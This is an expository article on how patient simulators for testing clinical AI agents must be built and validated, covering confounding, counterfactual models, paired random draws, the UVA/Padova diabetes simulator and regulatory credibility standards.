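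Researchers still cited optimistic estimates from records after the dispute. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician's advice, cites an estimate that such systems could cut mortality from about 13% to about 5%. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had experts rate the possible treatments for each case, which gives a standard for judging physicians' choices that doesn't come from the records. But these ratings measure agreement about good care, and the study's estimate of how the AI's advice compares with the original doctors' treatment still comes from data on past patients. Zhao's review finds that work based on past records still dominates the field.

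### Tests on artificial data

With real records, nobody knows the true effect of a treatment on each patient. Researchers can get around this by generating artificial patients from equations, training a model on their records, and comparing the model's answers with the equations'. A widely used example simulates lung tumors under chemotherapy and radiotherapy:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t\left(1 + \rho \log\frac{K}{V_t} - \beta_c C_t - (\alpha d_t + \beta d_t^2) + e_t\right).$$

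Here $V_t$ is the tumor's volume on day $t$, $K$ is the largest volume it can reach, and $\rho$ sets how fast it grows. Chemotherapy at concentration $C_t$ and radiation at dose $d_t$ shrink the tumor by amounts that depend on $\beta_c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The term $e_t$ is random noise.

The researchers also decide how the artificial doctors behave. The chance of treatment on a given day is

$$P(\text{treat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\bar{D}_t/13 - 0.5)}},$$

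where $\bar{D}_t$ is the tumor's recent average diameter in centimeters and $\gamma$ sets the amount of confounding. At $\gamma = 0$, every patient has a 50% chance. At $\gamma = 10$, a patient with a 9.75 cm tumor has a 92% chance and one with a 3.25 cm tumor has an 8% chance. After training, the model predicts each tumor's size under treatments the patient didn't get, and the researchers run the equation to see what would really have happened.

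Models designed to correct for confounding have generally done better on this test than ordinary predictive models, especially at high values of $\gamma$. This shows that the correction works when the data meet its requirements. The artificial doctors look only at tumor size, which is in the records, so there are no unmeasured common causes of treatment and outcome. The equation for $P(\text{treat})$ never reaches 0 or 1, so every treatment remains possible for every patient, although some combinations become very rare. The treatments are also perfectly defined. A model that fails under these conditions shouldn't be trusted with real patients, but passing the test doesn't show that a model can handle unmeasured common causes, which are the main difficulty with real records.

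A harder test would let the artificial doctors act on something the model can't see. Developers of learned patient models could run this test with a physiological engine such as Pulse, by having the artificial doctors respond to a sign of illness that never enters the record. They could then measure how quickly the error in the estimated effects grows as the doctors rely more on that sign. The test wouldn't show how much real doctors rely on information that isn't in the record.

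### How much richer records and trials can help

Defenders of learned models reasonably reply that intensive-care doctors base many of their decisions on monitors and laboratory results, which are in the record. Nurses' and doctors' notes often describe the rest, such as a patient who "looks worse", and a model built on an LLM can read them. As records improve, the unrecorded reasons for treatment should matter less. The remaining errors may be small enough to correct with randomized trials.

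Records can give good estimates of treatment effects when researchers choose the question and the patients carefully. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used insurance claims to imitate 32 randomized trials. Its estimated effects had a correlation of 0.82 with those in the trials, and 0.93 in the half of the comparisons that imitated the trial closely. But these comparisons mostly concerned the choice of a long-term drug, which doctors may make partly out of habit. Doctors adjust vasopressors from hour to hour as a patient's condition changes, so confounding is likely to be much stronger for these doses.

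Trials can correct a model because they assign treatment at random. Suppose the invented hospital's chart is right about severity for 80% of patients, so its model estimates that treatment raises the death rate by 4.6 percentage points. A trial there would show that treatment lowers the death rate by about 7.5 points. The 12.1-point difference is an estimate of the model's bias, and developers could adjust the model until a simulated version of the trial matched the real result. The trial would need about 460 patients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the benefit.

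This corrects the average effect of one decision, for patients like those in the trial. The developers would still not know how much to correct the effect for severe cases and how much for mild ones, unless the trial were large enough to estimate both. Longer plans are even harder to correct, because two options at each of 13 decisions give 8,192 possible sequences of treatment, and a trial can compare only a few of them directly.

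## What a dynamic simulator must represent to measure treatment effects

Before a trial can correct a simulator, researchers have to make sure that both measure the same quantity. For a clinical agent, that quantity is usually the effect of a whole policy rather than of one drug:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_{30}(\pi_{\text{agent}}) - Y_{30}(\pi_{\text{usual}})\,].$$

Here $Y_{30}$ is 1 if a patient is alive after 30 days and 0 otherwise, $\pi_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi_{\text{usual}}$ is the policy of the hospital's doctors. The average is over a stated population, such as adults who arrive with pneumonia and signs of sepsis. Changing the outcome, either policy, or the population can change the measured effect. For example, an agent that does much better than a policy of never treating anyone may do no better than the doctors.

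Drug regulators call a definition like this an estimand. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), researchers also choose in advance how to handle events such as stopping a drug, adding another or dying. Suppose the agent starts the man with pneumonia on one antibiotic and switches him to another on the second day. Researchers could record whether he survives, regardless of the switch, count the switch as a failure, or estimate how he would have done without it. The first option is usually best for testing an agent, because noticing that a drug has failed is part of the agent's job.

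The FDA warns against averaging a measurement over survivors alone when a treatment saves lives. Suppose 80 of 100 patients survive under usual care, with an average blood pressure of 80 mmHg. Under the agent's care, the same 80 survive with the same average, along with ten sicker patients who average 62 mmHg. The survivors' average falls to 78 mmHg, so the agent appears to have worsened blood pressure, when the average fell only because ten more patients survived.

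### A small model of an infection

A constructed example shows how the parts of a simulator affect $\Delta$. Let $B$ be the number of bacteria in a patient's body, relative to the number on arrival. Without treatment, $B$ grows at a rate of 0.1 per hour, and once treatment starts, it shrinks at 0.2 per hour. If treatment starts at hour $s$, the load after a day is

$$B(24) = e^{\,0.1s \,-\, 0.2(24-s)}.$$

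Starting treatment at hour 2 leaves a bacterial load of 0.015, about one sixth of the 0.091 left by starting at hour 8. Without treatment, the load would be 11.

A simulator must represent the untreated course of an illness as well as the drug's effect. Suppose another patient has a mild infection whose load falls exponentially without treatment, at a rate of 0.1 per hour. After 24 hours, his load is also 0.091. A simulator in which patients recover only with treatment would credit an agent for giving him an antibiotic he didn't need.

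Patient records often don't show how a disease would develop without treatment. *Neural Pharmacodynamic State Space Modeling* (2021) presents a model of disease progression and tests it on artificial patients. Their initial traits determine how the disease would develop untreated, and a separate function adds the drug's effect. But the paper's real data come from 1,143 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and each person's timeline begins when treatment starts. Any untreated course that a model infers from such data is largely extrapolation.

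### Dose, duration and onset

So far, the drug is either on or off. To include dose, let $C$ be its concentration, in units where $C = 1$ gives half the maximum effect:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = B\left(0.1 - 0.4\,\frac{C}{1+C}\right).$$

At $C = 3$, the bacterial population shrinks at 0.2 per hour, as before. The drug's effect saturates, so doubling the concentration to 6 raises this rate only to 0.24, and no concentration can raise it above 0.3. Below $C = 1/3$, the infection grows despite the drug.

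Suppose one dose raises the concentration by 3, and the body clears half of the drug every two hours. The infection then starts growing again a little over six hours after the dose. The load at hour 24 depends on how the agent schedules the drug:

| Treatment | Load at hour 24 |
|---|---|
| One dose at hour 2 | 2.2 |
| One double dose at hour 2 | 1.2 |
| One dose at hour 2 and another at hour 14 | 0.5 |

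The same total amount of drug works better in two doses than in one. A simulator that only records whether the patient has received antibiotics can't distinguish these plans. It would also misestimate the effect of delay, because a single dose at hour 8 leaves 2.3, almost the same as a single dose at hour 2. In the original model, starting earlier helped because it gave the patient six more hours of effective treatment.

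An error in the time a drug takes to work can also distort the cost of delay. Return to steady treatment at $C = 3$, but suppose it has no effect for the first three hours:

| Treatment starts | Immediate effect: highest load | Load at hour 24 | Three-hour onset: highest load | Load at hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | 1.2 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 0.037 |
| Hour 8 | 2.2 | 0.091 | 3.0 | 0.223 |

The late start still leaves about six times as many bacteria as the early one, but the difference grows from 0.076 to 0.186. The effect on the patient could be even larger. If organs begin to fail when the load reaches 2.5, waiting until hour 8 does no lasting harm in a simulator with immediate onset but leads to organ failure in one with a three-hour onset. In the Clinical Environment Simulator, antibiotics take effect within 15 to 30 minutes, whereas real patients with pneumonia often take a day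 or more to improve noticeably.

The threshold of 2.5 is also an assumption, and it is the only part of the model that connects bacteria to an outcome that matters to patients. Any rule that links the course of an illness to survival or disability needs its own evidence.

### What the agent can't see

Doctors cannot observe $B$ directly, so the simulator has to track it separately from the temperature or lactate value that the agent receives. Liu and colleagues would call such values partial measurements.

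Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, showed what can happen when part of the state is missing. They wrote a simple sepsis simulator with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments. A fifth of the patients had diabetes, which made their glucose fluctuate more. A policy with access to all of this information treated 1,000 simulated patients. Oberst and Sontag then removed glucose and diabetes from the records, trained a model on the rest, and used it to find a new policy.

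According to the trained model, the new policy was better than the original, but it was worse when Oberst and Sontag ran it in the full simulator. The new policy sometimes stopped all treatment while a patient's glucose was dangerously low. It did this because low glucose was fairly rare, and the model had learned that patients whose other three vital signs were normal usually went home once treatment stopped.

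Test results must also arrive after a delay, or an agent that waits for a culture before treating will do as well as one that treats at once. The results need errors too, because an agent gains nothing by repeating a surprising test before acting on it if every value is accurate.

The sepsis simulator in *Model-driven engineering for digital twins* stores the patient's state separately from the measurements it displays. For carbon dioxide, it displays a random number from the range for the patient's current level. The highest level covers 71 to 120 mmHg, so readings of 75 and 115 could come from a patient whose condition hasn't changed. Real blood gas analyzers are far more consistent, so an agent could reasonably mistake this noise for a sudden deterioration.

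### Harms and differences between patients

In the infection model, more drug is always better, so the best policy is an unlimited dose. One remedy is to subtract points for heavy treatment. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026) does this in a tumor simulator, where a plan has to shrink the tumor while keeping treatment intensity low. The penalty discourages overdosing, but it doesn't change the simulated patient's health. The antibiotic gentamicin can damage the kidneys, which also clear it from the body. After such damage, an ordinary dose stays in the blood longer and can do more harm. To test whether an agent would notice this and lower the dose, the simulator has to make the patient's kidney function decline.

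Simulators also need to model the effects of wrong treatments and of drug combinations. In the Clinical Environment Simulator's recovery rule as written, extra drugs have no effect, so an agent could improve its patients' chances by ordering the standard treatments for several diseases at once. On a real ward, some of those patients would bleed or have a dangerous drug interaction.

Differences between patients can make an average misleading. Suppose the drug works as before in half of the patients, but the other half have resistant bacteria that keep growing at 0.1 per hour. A simulator with one average patient would use a rate of −0.05 after treatment. If treatment starts at hour 2, the simulated patient would have a load of 0.41 at hour 24, while half of the real patients would have a load of 0.015 and the other half a load of 11. An agent that checks for resistance and changes the drug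 could save many of the patients with resistant bacteria, but it would get no credit for this in the simulator.

### Treatment at home

Patients at home, with no nurse to give them their drugs, may stop taking them, and a simulator that ignores this will exaggerate the effect of prescribing them. *Constructing Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (2014) simulates people with type 2 diabetes who may need additional drugs over time. At each visit, their doctor measures HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over the past few months, and adds the next available drug if it is above 8%. The patient may then stop taking the new drug. The next state depends on HbA1c, the number of drugs added so far, and whether the patient stopped.

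*Constructing Stabilized Dynamic Treatment Regimes for Censored Data* (2018) uses a similar simulation, in which patients stop a drug because of side effects and move to the next one. Metformin has an effect size of 0.14, which the 2014 paper treats as a 14% reduction in HbA1c, so it would lower a value of 9.0 to about 7.7. If three patients in ten stopped taking it, the average would fall only to 8.1. An agent that arranges an early return visit could find those patients and offer them another treatment, but its score can reflect this only if simulated patients can stop taking the drug.

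A simulator can also include adherence in its definition of success. Shawon and colleagues built their antidepressant simulator on 466,752 courses of treatment, and counted a patient as responding if they took the drug for at least ten weeks without switching or adding another. This definition is practical because health records rarely include regular measurements of mood. But it counts patients as responding if they keep taking a drug that doesn't help, and it misses those who feel better and stop after eight weeks. An agent that scored well on this measure would be good at choosing drugs that people keep taking, which is only partly the same as choosing drugs that relieve depression.

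### Chance and paired runs

Two patients in the same state can respond differently to the same treatment, so a simulator needs randomness. Without it, an agent could look good because its approach suits the one course the simulator produces. But randomness makes small effects hard to see. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues point out in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) that even a vaccine that only does good can appear to increase disease, because the difference between two simulated epidemics includes random noise as well as the vaccine's effect.

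Researchers can remove much of the noise by running the same simulated patient twice, with the same random draws but different treatments. Suppose 20% of patients die with late treatment and 15% with early treatment. For each patient, the simulator draws a number $U$ between 0 and 1, and the patient dies if $U$ is below the risk.

| Value of $U$ | Share of patients | Late treatment | Early treatment |
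|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | 15% | Dies | Dies |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 5% | Dies | Survives |
| Above 0.20 | 80% | Survives | Survives |

With $M$ pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{1}{M}\Big(\text{Var}(Y_{\text{early}}) + \text{Var}(Y_{\text{late}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_{\text{early}}, Y_{\text{late}})\Big).$$

With separate draws, the covariance is zero and a standard error of one percentage point requires 2,875 pairs, compared with 475 with shared draws. Klein and colleagues reduced the number of simulations more than tenfold in some of their applications.

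According to *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026), starting two runs from the same random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws) usually isn't enough to keep chance events the same in both. If the agent orders an extra lactate test in one run, the simulator uses a draw for the error in that test, and every later event gets the draw meant for the one after it. A patient might then develop a blood clot in one run but not in the other, only because the test shifted the draws.

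Buffalo and colleagues solve this by tying each draw to a specific event, such as "clot, patient 12, hour 14", so the event gets the same draw in both runs regardless of what came before. They also describe checking for such errors by adding a placebo that uses random draws but has no effect. If any patient's outcome changes, the runs aren't properly matched.

Pairing runs would be difficult in simulators where an LLM writes the vital signs, because a small change in the text it receives can alter everything it writes afterwards. Such simulators can still estimate average effects, but they need more runs. Pairing also doesn't correct a wrong transition rule. If confounding has distorted the two death rates, the estimated difference between them will be more precise but still wrong.

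### What would have happened to one patient

No trial can show whether a particular patient who died would have lived with earlier treatment. Paired runs give an answer, but it depends on the decision to use $U$ in the same way for both treatments. In the table above, early treatment saves a quarter of the patients who die with late treatment and harms nobody. If patients treated early died when $U$ was above 0.85 instead, the death rates would still be 20% and 15%, but early treatment would save everyone who died with late treatment and kill a different 15% of patients, who would have survived with late treatment.

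A randomized trial can't distinguish these two possibilities, because each patient receives only one of the treatments. In this example, researchers could choose between them by making the often plausible assumption that early treatment never kills anyone whom late treatment would have saved.

With more than two outcomes, the problem is harder. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four categories, which could be a patient's situation after a week:

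| | Home | Ward | Intensive care | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Treatment B | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a patient who received A is on the ward. To estimate his outcome under B, the simulator can divide the range from 0 to 1 into a segment for each outcome and reuse the random number that determined his outcome under A. If the segments follow the order of the table, he would have been in intensive care, but if the last two segments are swapped, he would have died. Both orders reproduce every percentage in the table.

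Oberst and Sontag propose a rule to exclude the stranger answers. B makes intensive care less likely than A does and leaves the chance of being on the ward unchanged, so it seems odd that B would have moved this patient from the ward to intensive care. Under their condition, called counterfactual stability, his outcome can change from $i$ to $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities under A and B. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives each possible outcome $j$ its own random number $g_j$, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the highest total:

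$$Y = \arg\max_j\,\{\log p_j + g_j\}.$$

To simulate the counterfactual, the program draws values of $g_j$ consistent with what happened under A, then replaces $p_j$ with $p'_j$. For the patient on the ward, this gives a 77% chance that he would still have been there and a 23% chance that he would have died.

Those figures depend on which model we assume. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that such assumptions "cannot be tested by data". Without such an assumption, the table is compatible with any probability of death from 0 to 100% for this patient.

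Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore calculate the full range of answers that fit the known probabilities. They also object to some of the Gumbel-max model's results. In one of their examples, the model raises the probability of a state from 60% to 65%, although the original run could have reached that state and didn't. They add a condition that rules this out. Together with counterfactual stability, it narrows the range in that example from 0–100% to exactly 60%. Data can't confirm the added condition either, so the narrower range is only as credible as the reasons for accepting that condition.

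Evaluating an agent doesn't usually require individual counterfactuals, because the average difference between policies depends only on how often each outcome occurs under each policy. In the example of late and early treatment, the average difference is 5 percentage points however the simulator uses $U$. The simulator still has to get both death rates right, but a trial can check those.

Individual counterfactuals are more useful for finding errors in a simulator. In Oberst and Sontag's sepsis test, about 10% of the patients had died but, according to the trained model, would probably have lived under the new policy. A doctor who reviewed those patients' charts could see the low glucose that the model had left out.

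### Uncertainty about the model

Simulating more patients reduces the noise from chance, but not the uncertainty about the simulator's parameters. In the infection model, suppose studies only show that treated infections shrink at between 0.1 and 0.3 per hour. Starting treatment late then leaves between 3.3 and 11 times as many bacteria as starting it early, and simulating more patients wouldn't narrow that range.

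For simulations in drug development, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) recommends accounting for "parameter and assumption uncertainties" and making a model's structure consistent with what is known about the drug and the disease. It also recommends more checking when a decision relies more on the model or when a wrong decision could do more harm. By that standard, a simulator that helps developers find bugs in an agent needs less evidence than one that a hospital uses to choose which agent will treat patients.

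Researchers can apply this advice by running both agents in many versions of the simulator, each with a different plausible set of values. If one agent performs better in nearly all of them, its lead doesn't depend on one particular assumption about the drug. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) takes a similar approach to individual counterfactuals. It notes that a change in dose may seem to prevent a bad outcome under a sepsis model's best estimate but fail in other versions that fit the same data. Its method looks for the smallest set of changes that would work in all versions.

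### Which claims need which parts

The parts a simulator needs depend on its purpose. *Medical world models in healthcare* screened 1,455 records and found only 14 studies that met its strict definition of a medical world model. It argues that predicting a patient's course, simulating a response to treatment and comparing alternative treatments are separate abilities that each require their own evidence. Different claims about agents also require separate evidence. Testing whether an agent gives standard care on time requires the fewest parts, and simulators with written rules already have most of them.

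| Claim about the agent | Quantity to measure | Parts the simulator needs | Parts it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives standard care on time | Share of patients who get complete treatment before a deadline | A clock, test delays, visible deterioration and a deadline based on evidence | Dose-response curves, long-term outcomes |
| It adjusts doses well | Time that a measurement, such as blood pressure, stays in a safe range | Hidden state, drug concentration, onset, duration, saturation, overdose harms, test errors and differences between patients | Survival, if the claim is only about the measurement |
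| It chooses the better of two treatments | Difference in survival or disability at a stated time | The untreated course, the benefits and harms of both treatments, differences in who benefits, a link to the outcome, chance and model uncertainty | Individual counterfactuals |
| It manages a chronic disease well over years | Difference in deaths, disability or complications over, say, five years | All the parts for choosing between treatments, plus slow progression, adherence, side effects, return visits and other illnesses | Minute-by-minute physiology |

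## How to check a dynamic simulator, and what its errors do to agents' scores

A simulator can have every part that a claim requires and still get the size of a treatment effect wrong. Developers can check for this in four ways. The weakest is to ask experts whether the simulated patients look plausible. A better check is to compare simulated courses with real records that the developers held back. A stronger one is to simulate a randomized trial that nobody used in building the simulator, and see whether the treatment effect matches the trial's. The strongest is to predict how several agents or treatment rules will rank in real care, then compare that prediction with how they actually rank.

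Consider again the invented hospital where treatment lowers deaths by 7.5 percentage points but the records leave out how severely ill each patient is. A simulator built on those records would do this:

| Check | In the simulator | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Some treated patients die and others recover | The same | Pass |
| Held-out records | 25% of treated and 16% of untreated patients die | 25% and 16% | Pass |
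| Randomized trial | Treatment raises deaths by 9 points | It lowers them by 7.5 points | Fail |
| Ranking of agents | An agent that never treats does best | An agent that always treats does best | Fail |

Even a simulator that passes the trial check can rank agents wrongly. Suppose a treatment's real benefit is 10 points for severe patients and 5 for mild ones, but the simulator applies the average of 7.5 to everyone. It would give the same score to an agent that treats only severe patients and one that treats only mild patients, although the first saves twice as many lives.

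Checking a simulator's ranking of agents is expensive because it requires a randomized comparison in real care, which already shows how those agents rank. The simulator becomes useful for evaluating new agents that weren't in the comparison.

### The UVA/Padova simulator

The best precedent comes from type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. An "artificial pancreas" combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm (the policy) that sets the dose. A bad policy can kill the patient. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator that the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova built to test such algorithms before people use them.

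Its core is a set of equations for glucose in the blood plasma, $G_p$, and in the tissues, $G_t$, which Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) set out in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*:

$$\frac{dG_p}{dt} = EGP + R_a - U_{ii} - E - k_1 G_p + k_2 G_t, \qquad \frac{dG_t}{dt} = -U_{id} + k_1 G_p - k_2 G_t.$$

The liver releases glucose at rate $EGP$, and meals add it at rate $R_a$. The brain and red blood cells use it at a constant rate, $U_{ii}$, and the kidneys excrete it at rate $E$ when plasma glucose is high. Muscle and fat take it up at rate $U_{id}$, and the terms with $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe its movement between plasma and tissues. Insulin lowers $EGP$ and raises $U_{id}$, both after a delay. Further equations describe how food passes through the stomach and gut and how insulin travels from under the skin into the blood.

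The algorithm gets readings from a simulated sensor rather than $G_p$ itself. The sensor lags behind blood glucose, drifts out of calibration and has random errors. When Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulated sensor's errors with those of 56 real sensors, the two distributions did not differ significantly.

The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is one set of values for the model's parameters, such as how strongly the person responds to insulin. In the first version, the values came from adults without diabetes, because nobody had good enough data on people with it. Dalla Man and colleagues explain that the developers kept the spread between individuals and shifted some averages. For example, they assumed that children respond more to insulin and adolescents less.

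Before seeking the regulator's acceptance, the developers checked that the virtual patients reproduced the range of insulin responses seen in real patients, glucose traces from children in a clinical study, and episodes of low glucose that researchers had induced in adults. In the simulator, one common type of control algorithm also tended to give too much insulin after a meal, causing low glucose a few hours later, as it had in people.

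Some of the simulator's most useful tests would be unethical in a trial. In one, the insulin pump jams and empties its 300-unit reservoir at full speed. Glucose falls from 110 to 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low glucose, in 37.5 minutes in a virtual patient who is very sensitive to insulin, and in more than two hours in one with low sensitivity. An engineer can use these times to decide how quickly an alarm has to sound.

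In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing insulin-control algorithms. In April it allowed a human trial of one algorithm based on simulation alone. Kovatchev and colleagues wrote that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good performance in people, and that simulation is "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials".

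### How the simulator compared with patients

The detailed comparison with patients came years after the FDA's decision. For *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (2016), Visentin took 96 glucose traces from 24 people with type 1 diabetes, recorded after dinner and breakfast on two occasions. For each trace, Visentin gave all 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real person, then picked the one whose glucose curve was closest to the real trace.

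Both the 2008 version and an updated 2013 version did very well when glucose was normal or high, with over 99% of points acceptably close. Low glucose was another matter:

| | Real patients | 2008 version | 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-glucose points acceptably close | – | 40.7% | 86.4% |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

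The version of the simulator that the FDA accepted produced about half as many episodes of low glucose as it should have. Low glucose is the main immediate danger of insulin, so an overly aggressive algorithm would have looked safer in the simulator than it was. The developers had not modeled how insulin's effect on glucose uptake gets stronger when glucose falls below a certain level. The 2013 version adds this effect, along with glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose.

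Even the 2013 figures overstate the simulator's accuracy, because Visentin chose each match after seeing the real curve. That tests whether anyone in the virtual population matches the curve, which is easier than predicting a given person's glucose. No single virtual adult could match the same person's glucose curves after both dinner and breakfast.

Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton (2024), in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*, ran a harder test with a related method. They used a randomized crossover trial in which each person tried two artificial pancreas systems, a hybrid one and a fully automatic one. From each person's data on one system, they built a virtual copy of that person, switched it to the other system and compared the result with what had really happened. (Unlike in a staged replay, the copy's glucose responds to the new insulin doses.)

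The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed in the target range. For the hybrid system, this was 84.9% in the simulation and 84.3% in the trial. For the automatic one, it was 76.6% in the simulation and 77.4% in the trial. The hybrid system's advantage was therefore 8.3 percentage points in the simulation and 6.9 in the trial. Time below the range again failed the test of agreement.

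This comes close to the strongest check, since the simulation ranked two treatment policies correctly and got the size of the difference roughly right. The size is more convincing than the ranking, because chance alone would rank two policies correctly half the time. Similarly, in *The Identifiable Virtual Patient Model*, an extra insulin dose at mealtimes lowered peak glucose by 26 mg/dL in another diabetes simulator, compared with 32 mg/dL in a clinical study. But the simulation used ten adults, and the clinical study was in children.

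An evaluator checking a simulator against real patients should compare the doses given as well as the outcomes. In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues tested virtual patients against a randomized trial of insulin protocols in intensive care. They built the virtual patients from 69 people in one arm of the trial and treated them by the other arm's protocol. Median glucose was 6.5 mmol/L in the virtual patients and 6.4 in the real patients treated by that protocol, but the virtual patients got a median of 4.5 units of insulin per hour and the real ones got 1.4. Part of the gap in doses probably arose because the hospital didn't follow the protocol as strictly as the program did. Matching glucose is also a fairly easy test, because a protocol that keeps adjusting the dose will bring very different patients to the same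 target.

### Why diabetes was a good place to start

The UVA/Padova simulator models one disease and mostly one drug. A sensor measures the outcome every few minutes, insulin works within hours, and the same person can try two treatments in the same month.

Even within these limits, the simulator improved slowly. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions gave the same glucose curve for a meal no matter when it was eaten. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) extended the simulator to a full day in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, ten years after the FDA's decision. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the simulator doesn't model exercise, which can lower glucose sharply.

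The man with pneumonia is a much harder case. He needs several treatments at once, his survival depends on organs that no sensor measures directly, and we can't repeat his sepsis to test a second agent. A simulator for an entire emergency department would need evidence like this for each disease and treatment.

### Models of diabetes over years

Researchers can check simulators of slow disease against trials that lasted for years. The best-known example is Archimedes, a model of type 2 diabetes and its complications that David Eddy and Leonard Schlessinger published in 2003. An independent committee chose 18 trials, half of which had not contributed to the model. Eddy and Schlessinger repeated each trial on virtual patients and made 74 comparisons with the real results. In 71 of them, the simulated and real results did not differ significantly, and the overall correlation between the two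 was 0.99.

Those figures are weaker evidence about treatment effects than they seem. A model can get a very high correlation just by distinguishing common complications from rare ones. If a drug cut deaths from 20% to 15% and the model predicted 20% for both groups, the correlation across 74 comparisons would hardly change. A result that "does not differ significantly" from a small trial may still be fairly inaccurate, because the trial's margin of error is wide. Villa-Tamayo's group avoided this problem by setting the largest acceptable difference in advance and testing whether the results fell within it.

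Developers of diabetes models have also compared them at the Mount Hood Challenge, a series of meetings where each group simulates the same trials. At the 2010 meeting, eight groups simulated large trials in type 2 diabetes, and their results varied widely. The models were generally better at predicting the relative benefit of a treatment than the absolute risk of complications.

That failure can distort agents' scores. Suppose a treatment prevents a quarter of deaths. If 20% of untreated patients die, it saves 5 of every 100 patients treated. A simulator with the correct relative benefit but an untreated death rate of 40% would show 10 saved, doubling the apparent advantage of an agent that uses the treatment more often.

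Trials can also disprove an assumption that a model depends on. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering blood sugar almost to normal would protect people with type 2 diabetes at high risk of heart disease. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, in 2008, after 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. A model that assumes lower blood sugar always lowers risk could not have produced this result, however well it fitted earlier data.

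### How much checking is enough

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers addressed this question for computational models of medical devices in its 2018 standard, V&V 40, named for verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, as in the worked example of the sepsis causal graph. Validation means checking whether the equations match reality.

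Under V&V 40, developers first state the decision they want to make and the model's exact role in it. They then judge the risk of relying on the model by how much it influences the decision compared with other evidence and how much harm a wrong decision would do. They need stronger evidence for the model when the risk is higher, and they have to show that this evidence applies to the intended use. For example, good agreement after a single meal is weak evidence that the model will be accurate over a week that includes exercise.

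The standard doesn't prescribe particular checks for patient simulators, but applying it to clinical agents might give something like this:

| Use of the simulator | Influence on the decision | Harm if it is wrong | Reasonable minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in an agent | Low, since more tests follow | Wasted work | Expert review |
| Choosing which agents enter a trial | Moderate | A good agent is dropped, or participants get a poor one | Agreement with earlier randomized trials |
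| Choosing an agent to treat patients without a trial | High | Avoidable deaths | Correct prediction of how earlier agents ranked in real care |

The 2008 decision on the diabetes simulator fits this scheme fairly well. The April permission relied entirely on the simulation, but the potential harm was limited because staff would be watching the participants.

The FDA adopted the same approach in its 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models in medical device submissions. The guidance distinguishes between checking a model against the data used to tune it and validating it against independent data. It covers models based on physics or physiology, but not purely data-driven ones such as EHRWorld. A draft guidance from January 2025 applies the two risk factors to AI models that support drug applications, much as M15 does for simulations.

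Researchers rarely report this kind of evidence. A 2025 review in *npj Digital Medicine* looked at 149 studies of "digital twins" in health, meaning virtual copies of patients or organs. Only 18 met the definition of the US National Academies, which requires a twin to represent a specific individual, update with that individual's data and make predictions that inform decisions. Only two studies mentioned verification, validation and the measurement of uncertainty. Failing to meet the definition matters little in a simulator for testing agents, since its patients don't have to be copies of real people, but it is more serious to leave out validation and uncertainty, because readers then can't tell how far to trust the results.

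### From a wrong effect to a wrong ranking

Suppose agent A gives a treatment to 90% of the patients who need it and agent B gives it to 60%. If the treatment lowers the death rate by $\delta$, the difference in deaths between the agents is

$$(0.9 - 0.6) \times \delta.$$

With a true benefit of 5 percentage points, A has 1.5 points fewer deaths. The table shows what happens when a simulator has a different value for $\delta$, if 23% of untreated patients die:

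| Effect of treatment in the simulator | Deaths under A | Deaths under B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points fewer deaths (correct) | 18.5% | 20.0% | A better by 1.5 points |
| 15 points fewer | 9.5% | 14.0% | A better by 4.5 points |
| 5 points more | 27.5% | 26.0% | B better by 1.5 points |

If the simulator exaggerates the benefit, the ranking stays the same but A's lead triples, so a hospital could decide to pay for A when the real gain isn't worth the cost. Getting the sign of the benefit wrong reverses the ranking. Confounding can cause this error, as it did in the invented hospital.

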